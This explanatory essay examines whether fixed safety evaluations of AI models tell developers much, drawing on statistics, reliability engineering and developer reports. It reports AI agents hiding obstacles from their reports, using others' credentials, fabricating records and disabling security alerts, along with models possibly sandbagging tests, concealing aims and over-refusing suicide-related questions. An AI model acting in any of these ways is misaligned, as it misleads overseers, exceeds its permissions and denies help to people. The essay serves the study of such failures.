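# Are static safety evaluations of AI models beside the point?

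## What a static safety evaluation is and what it decides

A static safety evaluation, or fixed test, gives an AI model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers against criteria written beforehand. Testers reuse the same tasks and criteria across models so they can compare a new model with the one it replaces. Developers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, run many of these tests before they release a model and publish results in a report called a system card.

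Static safety evaluations take their format from computer science, where researchers have long compared programs on a shared test set kept out of the training data. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). They point out that older tests measured how well a system did its job, whereas safety benchmarks measure its potential to cause harm. Organisations devoted to safety testing are only a few years old. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found the one now called METR, and when TIME profiled it in March 2024, its policy director said, "The evals [evaluations] are not ready." Anthropic had already conceded in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that many existing test suites were of limited use for judging what models can do or how safe they are.

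In November 2026 Anthropic published advice on building safety tests. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its explanation that "safer than its predecessor" means the new model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Some critics go further and argue that static safety evaluations miss what matters. To judge that criticism, readers need to know roughly what goes into a score.

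### Inside one test

When OpenAI added GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT on 23 November 2026, it published the result of a test on difficult conversations with under-age users. The subjects included eating disorders, emotional dependence and age limits, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026). Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 followed safety policy at a rate of 91 to 94%, compared with 77 to 80% for GPT-6.

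Each item in such a test begins with a prompt. For example, a user who has given her age as fourteen might write that she has skipped every meal since yesterday and wants to keep her mother from noticing. The prompt can also be a whole conversation, because a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth, as Anthropic warns. For an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out work, the item is a simulated task. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the GPT-6.2 system cards cover tests of whether a model conceals or misrepresents an obstacle that stopped it from finishing. A tester might ask for a sales summary, make one of the source files unreadable, and check whether the agent's report mentions it.

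The model then responds, preferably several times, since the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. The tested model differs somewhat from the product people use. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a May 2026 model, OpenAI explained that it runs these tests on the base model, without the safeguards of the surrounding system. A poor score may therefore overstate the danger to users.

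A grader then judges the model's behavior. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts evaluation methods by who or what does the grading. A rule can grade anything a program can check, such as whether an agent deleted a file it had no permission to touch. Simple rules can't determine whether a reply to a hungry fourteen-year-old was safe and kind, and human experts are slow, so developers use other models. Anthropic uses its own models to grade Claude on subjects such as self-harm. Yet its guidance for outside researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, lists using a model to grade itself or related models as a common fault, and asks testers to check their graders against human experts.

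Graders make mistakes. GPT-5.2 Instant scored below its predecessor on one test, and when OpenAI investigated, it attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to an apparent worsening in the model's answers about illicit activity. From the score alone, OpenAI could not have distinguished the two causes.

The grader needs a criterion, and the results depend heavily on its wording. In December 2025, OpenAI graded GPT-5.2 on a criterion called "not_unsafe", which an answer passes if it contains nothing that the relevant company policy disallows. A model that refused every request would score very well. Ryan describes Anthropic's example of a model that refuses all questions about suicide, which earns it a high refusal score but leaves a person in crisis without help. Anthropic therefore advises testers to measure over-refusal (rejecting requests that deserve an answer) as well as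 harmful compliance. It reported both for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish account of the GPT-6.2 results, mentions a slight rise in needless refusals alongside the gains.

The public usually sees a rate, the share of items that the model passed. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks they examined rely mainly or solely on such a rate, and that only 36 distinguish degrees of harm. Most of the benchmarks therefore count a clumsy sentence and a lethal instruction equally, as one failed item each.

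The precision of the pass rate also depends on the number of items. For a pass rate *p* over *n* independent items, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-message tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. At a pass rate of 92%, those minimums give margins of about 1.7 and 5.3 percentage points. GPT-6.2's gain of at least 11 points on the teenage conversations would be detectable even with 100 items per model, but a gain of two points would not.

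That margin covers only the chance variation from drawing these items rather than others like them. It doesn't cover differences between the items and real use, which can be in coverage or in distribution. Coverage is the share of the situations met in use, or of the failures possible there, that a test represents. The distribution of use is how often each kind of request and setting occurs once the model is deployed. A test can include every important situation and still weight them differently from real use, sometimes on purpose. OpenAI built the GPT-5.2 items around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. If a model fails 8% of such hard conversations, and they make up one in a thousand of all conversations, they contribute 8 failures per 100,000 conversations. If they make up one in ten, they contribute 800.

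Developers know about the gap between tests and deployment. OpenAI wrote that tests of models that work unattended for long stretches are most useful when they match the distribution and length of real deployments. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) similarly say that traditional prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests.

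### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The teenage conversations and the concealed obstacles are behaviour evaluations, which measure what a model tends to do in a given situation, while capability evaluations measure what it can do. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes several capability evaluations from the system card for the two GPT-6.2 variants that OpenAI released first. In one, the model receives the code and logs of a failed research experiment and has to find the cause. In another, it has to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy. Neither task is harmful, but OpenAI runs them because a model that does well could speed up the development of its own successors.

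A low score on a behaviour evaluation scored like the teenage one is fairly strong evidence of a problem because, grader errors aside, the model repeatedly did the unwanted thing. A low score on a capability evaluation is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to get a high one. That is why METR, in the work that TIME described, searched for the best prompts, supplied tools and gave models extra training before concluding that the models could not copy themselves across the internet. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues more generally that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's capability, because the model did at least this much, but not an upper bound.

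The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra show why a low score can be hard to interpret. By thezvi's reading, the model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own tests at one level of difficulty. Two outside evaluators got different results, with Sequitur Research finding large improvements and SecureBio finding a mixture. thezvi's best guess is that the model sensed it was being tested and held back. Differences between the tests might explain the results just as well, and a low score alone cannot settle which explanation is right.

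If a model passes all 1,000 items in a behaviour test, the data are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000 on similar items (statisticians call this the rule of three), and they are little evidence about other kinds of items. A model can also pass because it is incapable of the harmful behaviour. Yu and colleagues observe that GPT-2, a weak early model, could not produce the weapon designs that make GPT-5 a worry, so the same clean record would mean much less for GPT-2.

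### Red-teaming and monitoring

Developers also look for misbehaviour through red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the model and adapt to its responses. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* mentions misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. OpenAI now gives part of this work to auditor agents, AI systems that alter a task, watch the response and try again. They have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search can find failures that nobody had listed, but it cannot measure how common they are, because the findings depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, as РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* notes in its summary of OpenAI's approach.

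Monitoring tracks the model's behavior in real work, inside the company or after release. OpenAI has extended it to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. In one internal case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Monitoring can reveal such behavior without a test author having to anticipate it. But monitors miss things, and rare failures may take a long time to appear, by which point the damage may be done. Users and tasks also change from month to month, which makes it harder to compare models.

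A fixed test lets evaluators compare two models because both face the same questions, but it gives up the chance to find unexpected behavior. OpenAI combines fixed tests with auditing. When its auditors expose a gap in the test suite, it validates the finding and builds a fixed test from it.

### What the results decide

Developers sometimes change a model because of its evaluation results. While preparing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI found that both models had become easier to jailbreak, or prompt into breaking their safety rules, and adjusted the boundary at which they refuse high-risk requests. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that models generally go through testing, fixes and more testing before anyone decides whether to release them.

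Capability results mostly inform decisions about safeguards. A release threshold is a test result or capability level at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold a model. OpenAI's thresholds include "High" and, above it, "Critical". OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and matched safeguards to each model's profile. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and planned to limit the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a small group of approved users. Anthropic instead offers a single model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share a *System Card* (2026). Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

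Developers seldom decide whether to release a model on the basis of fixed tests alone. OpenAI says that it also draws on observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. A worse score does not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models after finding that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, and it published the finding.

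### Three different complaints

Critics of fixed tests claim that the tests are insufficient, that their value decays, and that they are beside the point. These claims are often conflated, but some notation can separate them. Let P(harm | pass) be the chance that a model causes serious harm in use given that it passed a test, and P(harm | fail) the chance given that it failed.

A test is insufficient if the probability of harm given a pass, P(harm | pass), is still too high for a pass to justify trust. Barnett and Thiergart hold this view of evaluations but still call them "valuable tools", and advise against making them the main way of ensuring safety. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks cover only predefined, known risks, and responded with ten recommendations for better benchmarks. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to learn much from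 test results about settings outside the test, but said in the same interview that the findings can be very meaningful. OpenAI accepts that exhaustive testing is impossible.

The claim of decay is that the gap between P(harm | pass) and P(harm | fail) narrows as a test ages. This could happen because leading models all come to score near the top, test items leak into training data, or models learn to recognise the test. OpenAI introduced its harder items because the older set had become, in its words, "relatively saturated". If this claim is right, it is a reason to replace tests regularly and trust old ones less.

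A test is beside the point only if the gap is zero or other evidence already supplies everything the score could add. (A test could also do net harm if a pass persuaded people to drop better precautions.) Only the claim that fixed tests are beside the point implies that developers could abandon them and lose nothing, and many critics do not make it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist comes close to making it about one use of the tests. On his reading of the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training, used the results to steer the training, and seemed to have an unstated rule to stop once the model passed enough of them. Any model released under such a rule will have passed, whether training fixed the fault or only taught the model to get through the test. If he has the procedure right, the final pass is little evidence that the model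 is safe, though the developer could still learn from the earlier failures what needed fixing.

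## The case that failures cannot be listed in advance

Critics of fixed tests often say that a language model's work is too complex to predefine. The phrase covers two claims. The first is that nobody can list the situations a model will meet. The second is that a list wouldn't be enough, because the right response depends on details the list leaves out. The first problem affects a test's tasks and the second affects its scoring criteria, so a tester can fix one and still have the other.

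The essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that red-teaming and audits, which at best check many known failure modes, cannot support a claim that a model is safe. In the essay's example, engineers can rate a metal rod for a certain load, time and temperature, and then check whether it holds. Language models have no such specification. People keep finding new classes of failure in them, and nobody has written down what a model must not do or where people should not use it.

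Several readers objected in the comments. One said that a rod in a car is equally safe whether or not a standard for rods exists. Another argued that people recognise some kinds of danger on sight and can look for them, so a failed attempt to make GPT-4 do something dangerous was at least some evidence that doing so is hard. The essay's author replied that anyone who can recognise unsafe behaviour already has an idea of what unsafe means. That seems right, but it is a large concession, because a tester needs some way to recognise a failure, which is much less than a complete list of failures.

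### When the right response depends on context

Conversations about suicide and self-harm show why it is hard to set criteria in advance. A novelist working on a scene, a researcher in suicide prevention and a person in danger may all type nearly the same sentence. Describing its own tests in late 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that users' intentions are often ambiguous and that the appropriate response is not always clear-cut. Refusing everyone doesn't solve the problem, as the earlier example of a model that turned away every question about suicide showed. A good reply in one country may also be a poor one in another. Anthropic's guidance for outside testers mentions slang, coded terms, crisis resources and cultural norms, which affect what users write and what they need in reply.

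Context also builds up over a conversation. Anthropic tested its models on single messages, on longer conversations, and on real conversations that older Claude models had started, sometimes badly, and the new model had to continue. It measured the percentage of responses that were appropriate.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Longer conversations | Continuing an older model's conversation |
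|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 are 1.4 points apart on single messages and 30 points apart in longer conversations. The columns use different scenarios, so the drop from one to the next doesn't measure the effect of length alone, but the single messages clearly didn't reveal a large difference between the models.

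These figures are stronger evidence against short tests than against fixed ones. A tester can write the context into the test item, as Anthropic did when it gave its models a conversation already under way. The remaining difficulty is how to judge the reply. Testers can break that judgement into parts, such as whether the reply pointed towards human help and whether it withheld details of methods, and have clinicians settle the borderline cases. Examiners mark essays this way, using a scheme fixed beforehand even though there is no single correct essay.

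Some criteria depend on a value judgement that no marking scheme can settle. Anthropic also measured whether its models would correct course in conversations where an earlier model may have flattered the user or agreed too readily. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did so 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Anthropic attributed Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasised pushing back, though its testers sometimes found the pushback excessive. Whether 37% is the better score depends on how much contradiction is good for people, which the test can't determine. Context-dependence is therefore a good reason to distrust crude measures such as a refusal rate, but a weaker reason to distrust fixed tests in general.

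### What the number of possible inputs proves

People often support the claim that nobody can list the situations by counting possible prompts. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible prompts 100 tokens long. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would be left, and a test with 1,000 items would cover practically none of them.

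Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes a similar argument in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a January 2025 Scientific American article about his paper in *AI & Society*. Chess has 64 squares and, by his figures, more possibilities than the universe has atoms. Language models are vastly more complicated, and users can type anything they can think of. He argues that testers can therefore examine only a tiny subset of the conditions that matter.

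The tested conversations are a tiny share of the possible ones, but that proves little by itself. The margin of error in a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population, so a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is about as accurate for a country of a billion as for a city. If testers draw 1,000 conversations at random from real use and the model fails in 50, its failure rate is about 5%, give or take 1.4 points, whether there are a million possible conversations or 10⁵⁰⁰. Similarly, a few hundred games are enough to find out roughly how often one chess program beats another, although the two will never play more than a tiny fraction of the possible games.

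The number of possible inputs matters to someone who wants a guarantee covering all of them. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made that argument around 1970 about a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and so he preferred to prove programs correct. Dijkstra was right about guarantees, but a developer who wants to know how often a model fails needs only an estimate, which sampling can supply.

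So the critic needs a further premise. The test items may differ from real use, users may search for inputs that make the model fail, or the failures that matter may be too rare to appear in any sample the developer can feasibly test.

### Unrepresentative tests and users who search for weaknesses

Engineers call the distribution of a program's use its operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that nobody can state a model's reliability without one. A model's failure rate in use is the average of its failure rates in different situations, weighted by how often each situation comes up. In Zhao's example, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions resemble the easier set four times out of five would get right answers about 84% of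 the time, but someone with the opposite mix would get them only about 62% of the time.

If the mix of situations in a test differs from the mix in real use, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Testers who deliberately collect hard cases can correct for this by weighting each result by how common its situation is in real use, provided they know how common it is. But they can only weight situations they have thought of, and a situation missing from the test has no effect on the result, however common it is among users. This makes the complaint about unlisted situations a serious one.

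Listing a situation may not be enough either, because users can phrase the same request in many ways. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues on LLaMA-2-13B, a small and now old model, in which reformatting prompts without changing their meaning shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A test with one wording per situation would have measured accuracy at only one point in that range.

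Often nobody knows how badly this affects safety tests. Stamatis and Hull (2026), of the company Slingshot AI, point out that safety evaluations for mental-health support rely mainly on small, simulated test sets, and that nobody has established how these relate to the language of real users. Sampling real conversations would do much to fix this, at least for common uses.

The size of the input space does matter when users search for weaknesses. Suppose that only one prompt in 10¹⁰⁰ makes a model misbehave. Nobody would meet such a prompt by accident, and no random sample would contain one. Yet out of 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts, 10⁴⁰⁰ would do so, and a determined user needs only one. Users don't have to search blindly, since each response gives them a clue about what to try next. Once they have found a weakness, they can use it again and tell others, so its rarity in ordinary use is no longer reassuring.

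A clean record on a fixed test is weak evidence of safety against that kind of user, because his prompts don't come from the distribution the test represents. A bad record is still informative, since a model that misbehaves when asked plainly is unlikely to resist someone trying to make it misbehave. Developers can also search for failures themselves, which is the purpose of red-teaming, but they can't be sure they have searched as long or as cleverly as everyone else will.

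### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials drawn from real use, with nobody attacking the model, and the model passes them all. Even under these ideal conditions, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, by the rule of three. A model with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing every trial. For large *n*, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

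After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 failures over 100 million conversations. This is an upper limit, and the true rate might be far lower.

A test with a million items has only about a 10% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the tester needs about 30 million items. In 100 million real conversations, users would meet the failure about ten times, which matters little if the result is a muddled recipe but a great deal if each case ends in a death.

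Real tests fall short of these ideal conditions, so their results support even weaker conclusions. Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses can hold much less information than 2,000 independent trials. If a test presents 100 scenarios in 20 wordings each, and a model always passes or fails all the wordings of a scenario together, the 2,000 results include only 100 independent ones. After a run with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 3% rather than 0.15%.

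Grading errors are a further obstacle. Suppose the grader wrongly marks one good reply in 1,000 as a failure. In 30 million trials it would raise 30,000 false alarms, and someone would have to read through them all to find the three or so real cases of the one-in-10-million failure.

Still, a developer shouldn't judge a model by how many kinds of failure it might have. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. So a test that catches the common failures and misses many rare ones may still catch most of the failures users would encounter.

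The calculation does not hold in two cases. The first is when a single failure is catastrophic, so that even one in 5,000 years is too many. The second is when there are so many kinds of rare failure that together they are common. A thousand kinds of failure, each occurring once in 10 million conversations, add up to one failure in every 10,000. A tester who ran a million trials would see about 100 failures, enough to estimate the overall rate quite well, but they would include only about 95 of the thousand kinds, so she still could not list most of them.

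### Aircraft, reactors and driverless cars

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures decades ago, when computers took over work in which a mistake could kill people. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), the requirement they quoted most often was that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation, though this requirement formally excluded software faults. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours, or over 340,000 years, without a failure.

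Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through the same difficulty at NASA in 1993. They considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten.

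They also considered whether testers could establish a program's reliability by fixing each bug as they found it and extrapolating the improvement. AI developers go through a similar cycle of testing and repair before a release. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair, 0.26% after the third and 0.08% after the sixth. The early repairs removed nearly all the failures, but if the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the standard for aircraft, and finding the last of those bugs would take some 340,000 years of testing.

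How much of this applies to a language model depends on how rare its failures have to be. Reactor engineers faced an easier task than aircraft engineers. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* reports a requirement of at most one failure per 1,000 demands for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England. About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to support that figure, if the trials resemble real emergencies. The software only has to act when something goes wrong, and other safeguards also protect the plant.

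Language models are much easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because developers can run thousands of identical copies at once and needn't wait for events in real time. Butler and Finelli allowed for faster testing of this kind. They calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test, the million years would shrink to 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, and to 16 days for one that receives one a month. They set such cases aside because flight computers take in ten or more inputs a second. They added that a tester must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For language models, this checking is the harder part of testing.

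A large developer could run and grade 30 million test conversations, which at a cent each would cost $300,000. If the developer can accept one serious failure in 10 million conversations, testing could in principle support the claim that the model fails no more often than that, provided the sample and the graders were good enough. But if the failure must never happen, such as decisive help with a weapon that could kill millions, the developer has the same problem as the aircraft engineers, and no feasible number of clean tests would be enough.

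Driverless cars fall in between. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far such cars would have to drive to show they were safe. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety through road tests alone and would need other methods as well. Neither they nor the makers of the cars concluded that road tests were worthless.

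### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Statistical methods can help estimate how likely unforeseen failures are, which critics often assume is impossible. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to his wartime colleague Alan Turing, for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Biologists use it to estimate what share of the animals in a forest belong to species they haven't yet caught.

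Applied to testing, the Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next trial shows a new failure type ≈ *N*₁/*n*,

where *n* is the number of trials and *N*₁ is the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once. The reasoning is simple. Take any one trial out of the sample and ask whether its failure type appears anywhere else. If it doesn't, that trial would have been a surprise to someone who had seen only the others. The share of trials that would have been surprises is *N*₁/*n*, and it is a fair guide to the chance that the next one will be.

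Suppose testers grade 10,000 real conversations and find 60 failures. Fifty-four belong to types that appeared at least twice, such as the model claiming to have run a search that it never ran. The other six are each the only example of their type. The estimated chance that the next conversation fails in a new way is then 6/10,000, or 0.06%. Without knowing what the missing types are, the testers can estimate that 100 million conversations would include around 60,000 failures of types absent from the sample, roughly a tenth of all failures.

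The method also works for a thousand failure types that each occur once in 10 million conversations. In a million conversations, about 90 types would appear exactly once, giving an estimate of 0.009%. The true combined rate of the 905 or so types still unseen is also 0.009%.

This is a good answer to the claim that unlisted failures are unknowable, but it holds only under conditions that safety tests often fail to meet. The trials have to come from the same distribution as later use. If somebody composed the test items, the formula estimates how many surprises remain among the kinds of items that person writes. The formula fails against users who search for weaknesses, since they deliberately change the distribution. It also depends on graders noticing new kinds of failure. If a model leaves a subtle flaw in code and every grader passes it, the flaw is not counted.

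The estimate is also rough because the counts are small. The testers could easily have found three one-offs or ten instead of six, and if they had found none, the formula would give zero, which is too optimistic. The answer also depends on how finely they divide failures into types. The estimate covers only frequency, so it would be the same for 60,000 clumsy sentences as for 59,999 clumsy sentences and one disaster.

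### Arvan's argument from finite evidence

Arvan's argument would hold even if testers had a perfect random sample of situations. During training, a model acquires a function, a rule that maps situations to responses, and testers can observe its responses in only a finite number of situations. Infinitely many functions give the same responses in those situations but different ones elsewhere, and some of them are dangerous. In Scientific American, he compares a model that has learned to tell humans the truth with one that has learned to tell them the truth until it gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. The two would give identical answers until that moment. He concludes that safety testing can at best produce an illusion of safety, and that the same is true of attempts to read a model's aims from its internal workings, since that evidence is also finite.

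That date has now passed, but the argument works just as well with a later one. It also works equally well on everything else. Nelson Goodman made the point in the 1950s with the invented colour "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". David Hume had asked two centuries earlier why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past. A bridge that has carried lorries for 40 years might obey a law under which it collapses next week. If finite evidence can never favour one such rule over another, then crash tests and drug trials also give only an illusion of safety.

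The argument also undermines Arvan's own remedy. He proposes to keep AI systems in line the way societies keep people in line, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad conduct. But the evidence that deterrence works on a given model would be its past behaviour under deterrence. That record is finite, and infinitely many functions fit it, including one on which deterrence stops working at some future date.

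People escape Goodman's puzzle in practice because they don't treat all rules as equally likely. They know something about how emeralds form and why bridges fall down, and nothing they know gives them reason to expect a change on a particular date. Arvan's defenders could reply that researchers know little of this kind about the inner workings of language models. That reply is fair, but it replaces a claim of logical impossibility with a claim about current knowledge. Training may well favour simpler functions over ones that contain arbitrary dates, but someone would still have to show that the simplest function fitting the training data is safe.

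A better version of the argument replaces the infinite list of functions with one possibility, that a model behaves well under test because it has aims it would rather not reveal. Arvan writes that the best strategy for a misaligned system is to hide its goals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before testing there is a 90% chance that a model is sound and always passes, a 9% chance that it has an open fault and passes one time in ten, and a 1% chance that it is concealing bad aims and always passes. After it passes, the chance of an open fault drops from 9% to about 1%, while the chance of concealment rises from 1% to 1.1%. The test could not detect a concealing model, but it still cut the total chance of something being wrong from 10% to about 2%.

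P(harm | pass) is well below P(harm | fail), so the test is not beside the point. But nearly all the reduction comes from a pass making open faults less likely. A reader who thinks concealment is the main danger, and puts its chance at 30% before testing, will find a pass far less reassuring than one who puts it at 1%. Much of the disagreement over Arvan's conclusion is about that initial probability, which the test result can't provide.

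Misleading good behaviour doesn't require a scheming model, either. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) collects cases from much simpler systems. In one, the researcher Charles Ofria was breeding digital organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. Ofria found that he had used the same inputs in every test, and that the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying while they were being measured. The organisms had no goals to hide, but his procedure removed all the fast copiers except those that happened to slow down in the test, so those survived. The fixed test failed because he used its results to decide which organisms lived.

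Arvan's argument is stronger for situations that testers cannot safely create. No language model has ever had control over critical infrastructure and the freedom to misuse it, so testers can only simulate that situation and hope the model would behave the same way in reality. Sampling theory doesn't help, because there are no real cases to sample. Confidence has to come from some understanding of why the model behaves as it does, or from never putting it in that position.

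## The case that tests go out of date as models change

A test that covers today's failures well can still lose its value, because developers keep replacing the models it was designed for. Tests age in several ways. An old test may give a model too high a score, or it may accurately score a way of working that people no longer use.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when leading models score so close to its limit that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 widely used tests of text models. For each test, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio, *R*. Their saturation index, exp(−*R*²), approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. Twenty-nine of the 60 tests scored 0.7 or more, which they count as high saturation.

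That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the error. To stop a few very large tests from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of items. Suppose the best model gets 94% on a test of 900 items and the fifth-best gets 91%. With 30 items in the formula, the index is 0.82 and the test counts as saturated, but with all 900 it is below 0.01. When the researchers used the real sizes, the ranking of the tests barely changed, but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category out of five. In addition, most of the 60 tests measure things like knowledge, reasoning and coding rather than safety.

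A saturated score no longer shows which of the leading models is better. That doesn't make the score wrong. If the test represents a task well, a near-perfect score may mean that models have mastered it, which is why Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral. Behaviour tests saturate too. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic wrote harder tests of its safeguards because the older ones were nearing saturation.

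Keeping the test items secret may not help much. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private tests, but their sample included only four private tests, so they could easily have missed a difference.

### Contamination and narrow repairs

A test is contaminated when its items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Contamination raises the score because the model can reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on a 2025 mathematics competition, and Anthropic said contamination might have inflated the score.

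The effect of a raised score depends on what the test measures. A model that has seen a list of harmful requests along with the approved refusals will look safer than it is. On a test of dangerous capability, however, a high score indicates danger, so a model that has memorised published hacking puzzles will look more dangerous than it is. Overestimating the danger is less harmful than underestimating it, but it can still mislead a developer about how fast the danger is growing.

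A developer can also make a behaviour score too favourable even if the test hasn't leaked. Suppose an agent doesn't report files it couldn't open. The developer trains it on many such cases and reruns the test, and the agent now reports every unreadable file. It may have learned to report obstacles in general, or it may have learned to report only unreadable files, in which case it still won't report a failed login. A test made up of unreadable files gives the same score either way.

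Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, place such cases under Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their survey of 373 studies treats test scores and training rewards as two versions of the same problem, in which optimising a proxy can make it diverge from what it is meant to represent. They also warn that a symptom doesn't establish its cause. If an agent passes the test but fails elsewhere, it may have been repaired only narrowly, or the other failures may always have had a different cause.

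Testers can check whether a repair was narrow by keeping some related failures out of training. If hidden file errors fall from 20% to 1% after the repair, but hidden login errors, which the developer never trained on, fall only from 20% to 15%, the repair was narrow. This check works only for related failures that somebody has thought of. Narrow repair seems the most dangerous way for a test to go out of date, because it looks the same as progress on the test.

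### Longer tasks and new tools

A test can also fall behind because people start using models for work it doesn't cover. If users move from asking single questions to running agents overnight, a score for answering single questions is still accurate for that task. It misleads only readers who apply it to the agents.

As a capability test goes out of date, its score becomes too low, which makes the model look safer than it is. Anthropic tested how much Opus 4.6 could speed up a piece of code. The best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold. The standard result was therefore less than half of what the same model could achieve.

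Test developers struggle to supply tasks long enough for the newest models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, often before release, rates cybersecurity tasks by how long they would take a human expert. If a leading model completes tasks of length *h* 80% of the time, *h* doubles every *d*, and the longest task in the set has length *L*, then leading models will complete even the longest task 80% of the time after about *d* × log₂(*L*/*h*).

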